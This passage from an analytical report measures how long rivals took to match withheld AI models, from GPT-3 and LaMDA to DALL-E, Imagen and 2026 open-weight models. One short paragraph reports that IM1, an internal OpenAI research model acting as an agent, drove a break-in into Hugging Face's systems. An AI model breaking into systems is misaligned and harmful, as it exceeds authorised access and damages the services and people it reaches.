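The hardest models to classify came from EleutherAI. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, co-founded the group in July 2020, and its original goal was to replicate GPT-3. It released the weights of GPT-Neo in March 2021, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J followed in June 2021 with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 with 20 billion.

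People had reasons to call models such as GPT-Neo and GPT-J matches for GPT-3. The models followed GPT-3's general design, and anyone could download and alter them. Their licences were also less restrictive than those of the larger models that came later. Meta limited OPT-175B to research, and BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in several sizes, so a customer using one of the small versions might have found GPT-J a fair substitute. GPT-Neo also let people study how a model of this kind works inside, or build a product without depending on OpenAI, neither of which was possible with GPT-3.

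But the largest GPT-Neo has only about one sixty-fifth as many weights as GPT-3 and is much closer in size to GPT-2. If the withheld capability is what the full GPT-3 could do, GPT-Neo did not match it.

GPT-NeoX-20B comes closer to qualifying, but it is excluded because it performed worse than GPT-3 on the benchmarks. Cottier estimates that its training took 9.3 × 10²² operations, 7% below his threshold, but such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, so the computation alone can't determine whether it qualifies. Its size doesn't rule it out either. Using a formula that DeepMind published in 2022, Cottier calculates that a model with about 15 billion weights could predict text as well as GPT-3 if it were trained on nearly four times as much text.

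The test that worked for GPT-2, whether a rival's model beats OpenAI's second-largest version, would be too lenient for GPT-3. A rival could pass it and still be far behind the full model. The second-largest GPT-2 was half the size of the full model, but the second-largest GPT-3 has 13 billion weights, less than a tenth of the full model's 175 billion.

These disagreements explain why published counts for GPT-3 differ so much. Latent Space writes that the "GPT-3 cycle" took 10 months, while Cottier gives 23 months. Both start in May 2020. Latent Space does not name the event that ends its count, but the only one on its timeline that fits is the release of GPT-Neo in March 2021. The 13-month difference therefore comes entirely from whether a much smaller model of the same kind is good enough to count as a match.

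Latent Space also gives six months for GPT-2, ending with the Brown students' full-size copy, so the two counts use different standards. Somebody who reads them side by side would conclude that open developers took less than twice as long to match GPT-3. If a match has to be roughly as good as the original in both cases, the wait grew about fourfold, from six months to between 23 and 26, which Cottier attributes mainly to the cost of computing. (The essay does warn that its timelines are "highly cherrypicked".)

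### Models that nobody outside knows about

Even with a fixed standard, public dates lag behind the capabilities themselves, because developers often finish a model long before they mention it publicly. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thinks both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Meta also took about four months to publish OPT-175B after training it. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had held back GPT-3 for months, "white-knuckling it" in case somebody else published first.

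The delays at the two ends pull in opposite directions:

public gap = gap between training dates + rival's delay − first developer's delay

The real gap between GPT-3 and Gopher was 14 months. OpenAI waited 7 months to publish and DeepMind waited 12, so the public gap should be 14 + 12 − 7 = 19 months, close to the 18 months between the two papers. If DeepMind had waited only as long as OpenAI, the public gap would have equalled the real one. In November 2021, an outsider would have thought that DeepMind had still not matched GPT-3, even though it already had a better model 11 months earlier.

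Public dates are enough for studying misuse by the public, because a criminal cannot use a model that DeepMind has kept internal unless somebody steals it. Finding out whether OpenAI was ahead of its competitors, or whether its silence slowed them down, requires the training dates. Where those are missing, a rival's announcement shows only that it had the capability by that date.

Outsiders may learn by accident about models that a developer never announces. In July 2026 Hugging Face, by then the main site for downloading open-weight models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation in August found that the main driver of the break-in was IM1, a research model that OpenAI had used only internally. Without the break-in, a count based on public releases would have missed IM1.

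### Weights that few people can run

The opposite error is to stop counting too early, on the day the weights appear. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that several steps can separate a model's announcement from its ordinary use. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and offered hosted access at once. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that day that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

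Moonshot published the model's 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July, eleven days after the announcement. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about a day and a half over a 100-megabit home connection. Almost nobody could then run the model at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends linking at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips on which large AI models run. Commey concludes that for people without such equipment, being able to download a model is still far from being able to use it.

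The 64 accelerators are recommended for running the model efficiently, but they are not a minimum. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, describes eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or eight comparable ones from AMD, as the easiest setup. Many more companies and universities could obtain eight than 64, though both setups use data-centre equipment. Any date for when K3 became "runnable" therefore has to specify the hardware.

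GPT-3's rivals had the same problem on a smaller scale. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B's 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes. The best AI chip of 2022 held 80 gigabytes, so a copy of the model in that format needed at least five chips. But people could rent chips, and Cottier estimates that running BLOOM for a day would cost about $240 and produce 150 million words. OpenAI would have charged about $4,000 for that many. Skill was the harder requirement, since he thinks setting this up would have taken an excellent computer science graduate with some training in language models about three months.

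Because people can rent access to an open model, there is also less reason to wait until it runs on a laptop before declaring an open match. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven companies already selling access to it, mostly at Moonshot's own prices. Moonshot kept some commercial control, since its licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. But a user whom Moonshot had banned could turn to another host, and an organisation with its own eight-chip server didn't need a host. A host's customers still depend on that host for access, so it is worth recording separately when the weights were published and when a version for home computers arrived.

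Commey expresses the difference between users in a short formula. If the weights come out at time zero, a given user can first use the capability at

min(T, ℓ)

where T is the time that user needs to get an adequate substitute elsewhere, and ℓ is the delay between publication and a working installation. For a cloud company with idle chips, ℓ was close to zero for K3. A small hospital that has to keep patient data on its own machines might never get the full model running. The delay can also be short for everybody. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models on the day it announced them in August 2025, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

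## Chatbots and reasoning models

In January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google announced a chatbot called Meena but did not release it. It did the same with a stronger successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Most people first encountered this kind of program as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, 34 months after Google announced Meena and 18 months after it announced LaMDA. ChatGPT was clearly not the first system comparable to Meena, so rivals matched Meena in less than 34 months. They took 18 months to match LaMDA if ChatGPT was the first system comparable to it.

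### Why Google held back

Google trained Meena, which has 2.6 billion weights, on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations. It could reply sensibly on almost any subject, whereas earlier chatbots contradicted themselves or fell back on "I don't know". In the test described in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the user had just written. ("That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but not a specific one.) A chatbot's score is the average of the percentage of replies that were sensible and the percentage that were specific. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Meena scored 23 percentage points higher than the existing chatbots tested.

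Google published a paper about its chatbot Meena and some of Meena's conversations. The company offered no demonstration, citing problems of safety and bias, but said it might make the weights available in the coming months. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) tested a Facebook chatbot instead because Meena was still unavailable.

The people who built Meena proposed a limited release like OpenAI's for GPT-2, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, also asked Google to give outside researchers access and to put a demonstration online. Executives let the Google Assistant team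 experiment with the chatbot but never approved a public version.

The engineers added data and computing power and renamed the project LaMDA. On 18 May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which the model answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google's announcement, *LaMDA*, warned that such models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a model trained on text the developer has vetted. Outsiders again had to rely on samples. Google Research's *LaMDA* labels one sample, a chat with LaMDA as Mount Everest, as cherry-picked but real.

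Those worries were about harm to other people, but later accounts put more weight on harm to Google. Fox Business's sources said executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising after several controversies, including a public dispute over the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims caused trouble internally. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that in December 2022, when ChatGPT was already popular, Pichai and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk".

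Google's worries about harming users and about embarrassing itself overlap, since a chatbot that abuses its users does both. Google had some reason for both worries. A company spokesman told Fox Business that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day, and in February 2023 Microsoft had to restrict its new Bing chatbot after it gave users wrong and sometimes unhinged answers. But neglect also contributed to the delay that gave rivals time to catch up. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes the Google co-founder as admitting in December 2025 that the company was "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and that it had underinvested in the technology and not taken it seriously enough.

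Google eventually let some outsiders try LaMDA, in a form that revealed little. In May 2022 it announced an app called AI Test Kitchen, which Quartz described as invitation-only, for selected academics, researchers and policymakers. The app opened on 25 August, 15 months after Google announced LaMDA, to small groups of people in the United States who had asked for access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google (2022) extended it to New Zealand that October. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* lists three demonstrations. In the first, users named a place and explored it in imagination; in the second, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks; and in the third, it talked about dogs.

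### BlenderBot and Meena

Facebook, now Meta, matched Meena in April 2020, three months after the announcement. Anyone could download its chatbot, BlenderBot, in versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion weights. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) showed raters one conversation with BlenderBot and one with Meena, and asked which speaker they would rather talk to at length and which sounded more human. The 2.7-billion version won 75% of the comparisons on the first question and 65% on the second. *LEGOEval* (2021) repeated the test and got 72% and 68%.

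This is better evidence of a match than exists for most withheld systems, but the raters could judge only the conversations that Google had published. Google had removed some toxic ones, which probably helped Meena. Its own employees held the conversations and knew which program they were talking to (some greeted it by name). The repeat found that other raters agreed, but it also relied on Google's published conversations, so it couldn't test whether they were typical.

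BlenderBot also won partly by writing more. Facebook's researchers set a minimum length for its replies, and they were about twice as long as Meena's. Without the minimum, the same model tied with Meena on the first question and got 46% on the second, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Raters could not tell that Meena, the chatbot Google withheld, was any better than BlenderBot, and this report counts a tie as a match. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022) mentions that BlenderBot echoed users' remarks, forgot earlier conversations and gave false information, but a match only had to be as good as Meena, not free of faults. The matching time for Meena is therefore three months. Because Facebook published BlenderBot's weights, the first rival match and the open match came on the same day.

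### Rivals to LaMDA

LaMDA is harder to measure because Google did not open it to free conversation, so outsiders could not collect their own chats to compare with a rival's. The end date therefore has to depend mainly on what each rival let people do.

Meta released BlenderBot 2.0 in July 2021, two months after the LaMDA announcement. It could search the internet and remember earlier chats, but its largest version had 2.7 billion weights against LaMDA's 137 billion. Size is weak evidence of quality, since raters had slightly preferred the 2.7-billion version of the first BlenderBot to the 9.4-billion one, but a fiftyfold gap is too large to ignore without a test. GPT-3 was comparable to LaMDA in size, and after OpenAI dropped its waiting list in November 2021, people could make it converse by writing the prompt as a dialogue. However, OpenAI had not trained it specially on dialogue, and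 that training was what distinguished LaMDA. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page for American users. Meta had built it on OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, so it was at least as large as LaMDA.

Character.AI was probably the closest to LaMDA in design. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 because it would not release their work, although Pichai had asked them to stay, and founded the company behind Character.AI that November. They opened a test version to the public in September 2022, 16 months after the LaMDA announcement. Users could talk freely to a chatbot playing Socrates or a psychologist, much as LaMDA had played Pluto. This was hardly an independent match, since the founders had learned how to build such a system at Google.

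The release of ChatGPT, 561 days after the announcement, is the safest end date. ChatGPT could hold an open-ended conversation, and people also used it to write television scripts and computer code. At the December 2022 meeting, Google's staff asked whether the company had missed its chance with its own system, which suggests they thought the two programs were similar.

A fair estimate is that rivals took 16 to 18 months to match LaMDA. Its main weakness is that neither end of the range is based on side-by-side ratings like those for Meena. Counting BlenderBot 3 as a match would shorten the estimate by a month or two, and counting GPT-3 would shorten it to six months.

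### The first Claude

Anthropic did not announce its first chatbot while withholding it, so there is no announcement date to count from. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, writes that training ended in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Depending on the account, ChatGPT followed three to nine months after Claude was ready. Amodei estimated a delay of roughly six months. Claude went on sale in March 2023.

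The company explained in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to release Claude because publicly available systems were no longer so far behind it. According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that by holding back to avoid a race, Anthropic had probably gained the world "a few months" and given up the lead in consumer AI. He was less sure when he spoke to Perrigo, saying he suspected the decision was right but that it was not clear-cut.

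Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, according to a June 2026 Reuters report carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could, and they released ChatGPT about two weeks later. OpenAI had earlier considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with its next large model, GPT-4. Reuters does not name its sources, but four of them described the order to hurry.

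OpenAI already had a strong language model, a team working on a "super-assistant" and a separate chat interface by its co-founder John Schulman, and it did not copy Claude. But it heard that a competitor was close, and this may have brought ChatGPT forward by about four months. If the Reuters account is right, the matching time was short partly because word of Claude reached OpenAI while Claude was still being kept from the public.

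The comparison's main weakness is that ChatGPT may not have equalled the Claude of 2022. Perrigo calls them similar products, but this describes their purpose rather than how well they worked. Anthropic implied that Claude had been well ahead of anything on sale and that the gap had narrowed by March 2023, but did not say that it had closed. The Claude that customers got in 2023 was also not necessarily the same model that Anthropic had trained a year before.

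### The hidden reasoning of o1

A developer can also release a system but withhold part of its output. OpenAI did this with o1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Users saw the answer and a summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning text.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the raw reasoning text from users. It wanted to monitor the text for signs of bad behaviour, which meant not training the model to make the text acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage. Reasoning text is very useful for distillation, because a rival's model can learn from every step as well as from the result.

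On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its reasoning in full and whose weights anyone could download. On the same day DeepSeek published several smaller models that it had trained on R1's output, which demonstrated that such text is useful for training other models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind o1-preview. He counts the days from when a proprietary model on general release first reached a given score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. This is a calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the level the follower has now reached. It equals the matching time here only because OpenAI reached that level and began hiding the text on the same day.

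The index scores answers, but OpenAI withheld the text of the model's reasoning. Outsiders cannot compare o1's reasoning with R1's because they have only R1's. R1 gave them readable reasoning from a model that answered about as well as o1-preview. The wait was even shorter if access through a public website is enough and the weights don't matter. DeepSeek showed the reasoning of a preview version, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview.

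### The olympiad model

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary school students. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had set out only a few months earlier to build a model that could think for hours and write proofs.

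In the same announcement, which Willison reproduces, Wei wrote that GPT-5 would come out soon but that OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. He called the model a research model and mentioned no danger. OpenAI most likely delayed because it did not yet have a product, so this case is weak evidence about restraint and better evidence of how long a laboratory's private lead can last.

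The lead over products then on sale was large. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini had failed to reach even the bronze threshold on the same problems.

OpenAI's lead over other laboratories was two days. On 21 July Google announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think system had also scored 35. On 1 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, Google released a faster variant of Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan. This variant reached only bronze level in Google's own tests, so it did not match the capability OpenAI was withholding. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians.

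The first open-weight model at gold level appears to be DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published on 27 November 2025, 131 days after Wei's announcement. It also solved five of the six problems. However, the problems and their solutions had been online for four months by then, whereas OpenAI and Google had tested their models on new problems. DeepSeek also built its model specifically for proofs, while OpenAI's was a general reasoning model. To reach gold level, DeepSeek had its model write and check many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek's model is therefore a good match for OpenAI's on olympiad problems, but it is uncertain whether it matches it on other tasks.

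One result suggests a far shorter time. Within days of the contest, two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write proofs, look for its own errors and correct them over many rounds. They reported correct solutions to five of the six problems, though they had suggested a method to the model for two of them. The same model had missed bronze when others ran it differently. On that evidence, a product already on sale had part of the ability that OpenAI was withholding, though using it took skill and patience.

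### Two cases from 2026

Developers of the leading general-purpose models of 2026 often sold access and withheld only the weights, so the relevant match is a rival model with open weights. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale on 9 June and, according to Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which equalled Fable 5.1's score on the same index and therefore exceeded Fable 5's. The matching time was 64 days for Fable 5.1 and at most 148 days for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 had the shorter time, although it was the better model, because both times are measured to the same Kimi release.

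Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind Fable 5 by Raschka's count. That figure is relevant only to someone who needs an American model, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed the same level four weeks earlier.

The index measures general ability, so it does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro equals the Claude models in hacking or biology, where Anthropic diverts some requests to a weaker model. Raschka points out that the comparison also leaves out private models.

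These are the dates for each case, with the weakest point of each comparison:

| Withheld | Start | End | Matching time | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Announced 28 January 2020 | BlenderBot, April 2020 | 3 months | Raters saw only the conversations Google had published |
| LaMDA | Announced 18 May 2021 | Character.AI, September 2022, or ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 16–18 months | No side-by-side ratings behind either end date |
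| First Claude | Trained by spring or summer 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 3–9 months | Unclear whether ChatGPT was as capable |
| Reasoning text of o1 | Released without it 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Scores compare the answers, not the text |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announced 19 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | 131 days | Solutions had been online for four months |
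| Weights of Claude Fable 5 | On sale 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | At most 148 days | An earlier open model may have reached the same score |
| Weights of Claude Fable 5.1 | On sale 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 64 days | One index of general ability |

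## Image and video generators

Between 2021 and 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta showed image and video generators that the public could not use. Rivals matched most of them in three months to a year. These estimates are less precise than those for chatbots, because a picture can't be marked right or wrong the way an olympiad proof can.

### How researchers score pictures

The usual automatic score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition program turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the lists for generated images with the lists for real photographs:

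FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ record how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The photographs normally come from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. A lower FID means that the batch of images more closely resembles the batch of photographs, but FID doesn't measure whether any one image fits its caption.

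FID often conflicts with human judgments. *CogView2* (2022) reports that further training on COCO improved a model's FID from 24.0 to 17.5, but human raters thought its images got worse. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), which tested 26 models, found a correlation of 0.59 between FID and human ratings of realism. The usual automatic score for how well an image fits its prompt had a correlation of only 0.42 with human ratings. Human comparisons are therefore better evidence that a rival has matched a model, but they require access to both models, so they are usually impossible when a developer withholds its own.

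### DALL-E

OpenAI announced DALL-E, a 12-billion-weight model, on 5 January 2021 and never released the full model. The earliest candidate for a match is CogView, a 4-billion-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) was published that May and linked to the code, the model and a website where people could try it.

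On 30,000 COCO captions, CogView had an FID of 27.1 and DALL-E had 27.5. CogView's lead was much larger when the researchers slightly blurred all the images before scoring them (19.4 against 28.0). CogView was at a disadvantage because it took Chinese input, which required machine-translated captions, and because its images were the best of 60 attempts, compared with 512 for DALL-E. But its developers also gave it an advantage by increasing the contrast of its images before scoring them. They also ran 2,950 human comparisons, but only against three older programs and real photographs, since they could not use DALL-E.

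A worse problem is that DALL-E's score seems uncertain. Ding and colleagues read their figure off OpenAI's graphs. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) lists DALL-E at 17.89 on the same collection. If that is the fair figure, CogView was well behind DALL-E.

The matching time for DALL-E is therefore about five months if CogView counts. In November 2021, *Vector Quantized Diffusion Model for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2021) reported beating both DALL-E and CogView on FID with a tenth as many parameters, so the matching time would be ten months if that score is trusted but CogView's is not. A more cautious estimate is 594 days, the time from DALL-E's announcement to Stable Diffusion, because people compared Stable Diffusion with DALL-E's stronger successor.

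### DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. It produced more realistic images at four times the resolution, and OpenAI admitted users gradually. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), access began with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then grew by 1,000 people a week. On 20 July the company began inviting a million people from the waiting list, as it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). The list ended on 28 September, the date of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022), 175 days after the announcement. (OpenAI's retrospective timeline places both DALL-E models a month earlier than their public announcements. The counts here start from the announcements.)

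Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, opened its image generator to everyone in July 2022, about three months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. According to Latent Space, Midjourney had been running a closed test since March, so it was working on its model before the announcement. The evidence that the two models were comparable is thin. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) judged in *State of AI Report 2022* that the models from Midjourney and Stability AI were "of similar capability" to those from OpenAI and Google, but this is expert opinion rather than a measurement.

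Stable Diffusion has better evidence behind it. Stability AI gave the model to just over a thousand researchers in early August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and published the weights on 22 August, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement. Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark*, asked 20 graduate students to rate images from both models. These are the average ratings, rescaled to percentages:

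| Task | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the right number of objects | 54.4 | 65.7 |
| Realistic faces | 70.2 | 81.7 |
| Objects of a specified shape | 57.6 | 56.8 |

DALL-E 2 was better at two of the three tasks, and its lead was widest on the easiest and hardest prompts. On prompts of medium difficulty, Stable Diffusion scored slightly higher overall. The test covered only 90 prompts, and the students were all in computer science, so small differences mean little.

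A year later, DALL-E 2 also ranked first for fitting the prompt in the broader test of 26 models, but versions of Stable Diffusion that other people had trained further on good photographs were close behind. Anyone could make such versions once the weights were public. One of them, Openjourney, was trained on pictures generated by Midjourney, a form of distillation, and raters found its images the most attractive across a range of art styles.

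Stable Diffusion as released was slightly worse than DALL-E 2, much as OpenGPT-2 was slightly worse than GPT-2. The standard for GPT-2 was whether the rival beat the developer's next weaker model. For DALL-E 2, that model was GLIDE, from December 2021. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), raters thought Stable Diffusion followed difficult prompts better than GLIDE, and they found the two models' images about equally realistic on one of two sets of such prompts. This was an easy test because OpenAI had published only a reduced version of GLIDE. Together with the students' ratings, these results are enough to call Stable Diffusion an open match at 138 days.

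Stable Diffusion went beyond matching DALL-E 2 in one respect that matters for misuse. OpenAI's filters stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures, and ETCentric reported that Stable Diffusion had no such filter. OpenAI was still withholding that ability when it opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion became available to download.

Users of Stable Diffusion also didn't have to wait for better hardware, unlike users of the rivals to GPT-3. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) notes that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware. One person could therefore use it alone and unobserved almost as soon as the weights were released.

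The 138-day gap between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion was short mainly because a capable group was already working toward such a model and the last step was cheap. It therefore does not show how long it takes to copy a model like DALL-E 2. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) described the method behind Stable Diffusion four months before OpenAI's announcement. Benaich and Hogarth put the cost of training Stability AI's model at under $600,000.

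### Imagen

Google announced Imagen on 23 May 2022 and released a paper and samples, but not the model. Google Research's *Imagen* gives misuse as one reason for withholding the model. Another was the training data, part of which came from a collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. Google also found that the model drew people less well than other subjects and tended to give them lighter skin.

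Imagen had a better FID than DALL-E 2, 7.27 against 10.39. Saharia and colleagues also wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, and showed raters eight images from each of two models for every prompt. The raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both image quality and fit to the prompt. OpenAI had let Google use DALL-E 2's images for this comparison, which almost nobody outside the two companies could have made because both models were withheld.

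Stable Diffusion followed 91 days after Imagen but probably didn't match it. No published test compares the two. The nearest evidence concerns *Muse* (2023), another unreleased Google model. Google's raters thought Muse's images fitted the prompt better than Stable Diffusion's on 70.6% of prompts, and preferred Stable Diffusion's on 25.4%. If Imagen was about as good as Muse, Stable Diffusion was clearly behind at fitting images to prompts, which was what Imagen did best.

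The better candidate is DeepFloyd IF, which a laboratory backed by Stability AI released on 28 April 2023, 340 days after Imagen. Willison (2023) notes that it was based on the Imagen paper. Stability AI reported an FID of 6.66, slightly better than Imagen's. Anyone who accepted a non-commercial research licence could download the weights. The developers held back the last of the model's three stages, which enlarges the image to full size, but users could substitute another upscaler. The largest version needed 16 to 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text-to-image model and open source*, so fewer people could run it at home than could run Stable Diffusion.

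Human ratings support this match less well than FID does. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* ranked DeepFloyd IF second to DALL-E 2 on prompts that required correct counts and positions. Google's raters had put Imagen ahead of DALL-E 2. Together, these results suggest that DeepFloyd IF was still behind Imagen, although the prompts and raters differed and OpenAI may have improved DALL-E 2 between the two evaluations. The best single figure for Imagen is 340 days, but it may be too short.

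These are the times to each release, whether or not it counts as a match:

| Withheld model | Midjourney open to all, July 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights, 22 August 2022 | DeepFloyd IF weights, 28 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, 5 January 2021 | 18 months | 594 days | 843 days |
| DALL-E 2, 6 April 2022 | 3 months | 138 days | 387 days |
| Imagen, 23 May 2022 | Under 2½ months | 91 days | 340 days |

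### Code without weights

A programmer known as lucidrains opened a public repository for an independent version of Imagen on the day Google announced the model. Latent Space records that Imagen was "implemented in PyTorch in 3 days". (PyTorch is a common toolkit for building AI models.) Changelog's *Imagen (Google's text-to-image neural net) implemented in Pytorch* told readers they could install this version with one command, though it was still unfinished. Three days would therefore be a hasty estimate of the time it took to match Imagen.

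The rewrite of Imagen's code could not draw anything, because nobody had trained its weights. Untrained weights are random numbers, so the output is random too. Google had trained its own version, using 256 of its specialised chips for the part that makes the first small image and 128 more for the parts that enlarge it.

In spring 2024, the project's documentation still answered the question of whether trained models existed with "Not at the moment", according to a copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Implementation of Imagen, Google's Text-to-Image Neural Network, in Pytorch*. It added that somebody would probably train one within the year. At that point the code had been public for almost two years, and more than 7,000 people had bookmarked it. A second rewrite, AssemblyAI's MinImagen, also went online without trained weights, which were promised for later.

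If the rewrite counted as a match for Imagen, the matching time would be less than a hundredth of what it is with DeepFloyd IF as the match. A group with chips and captioned images could start from the rewritten code, just as the Brown students had started from Grover's code. But the rewrite belongs with Nvidia's Megatron as a step that makes a later match easier. A simple check for a match is whether an outsider could type a prompt and get a picture on the date it is said to have happened.

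### Why chosen samples lengthen the count

Developers naturally choose good samples when they announce a withheld model, which causes the opposite error of making rivals look slower than they were. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) explains that a separate program ranked 512 attempts for each caption and the page displayed the top 32. OpenAI added that this selection could have "a dramatic impact on sample quality".

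The arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. The page showed one attempt in 16. If the ranking program picked well, a model that drew a good picture only one time in 16 could have filled the page with good pictures. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good picture, a developer who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one, while a user who tries once has only a 5% chance.

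Choosing the subject matter has a similar effect, even without choosing among attempts. Google showed raters a picture by Imagen and a real one, and asked which looked more like a photograph. They picked Imagen's 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when Google left out every prompt that mentioned people. None of the prompts for the images on Google's announcement page mentions a person.

This lengthens the apparent matching time because outsiders see the withheld model at its best and the rival as it is on an ordinary day. They will not agree that the rival has caught up until its typical picture is as good as the original's chosen ones. If choosing samples adds s points to the apparent quality of the original, and rivals improve by r points a month, the count comes out too long by about

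s ÷ r months

The published scores for DALL-E contain some of this bias, since OpenAI chose from 512 attempts and CogView's developers from 60. The bias can also favor a rival, when the rival announces its model with samples it selected. Giving both models the same prompts and the same number of attempts avoids the problem, as in the graduate students' test of DALL-E 2, but this is possible only once outsiders can use the original model.

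### GPT-4o's image output

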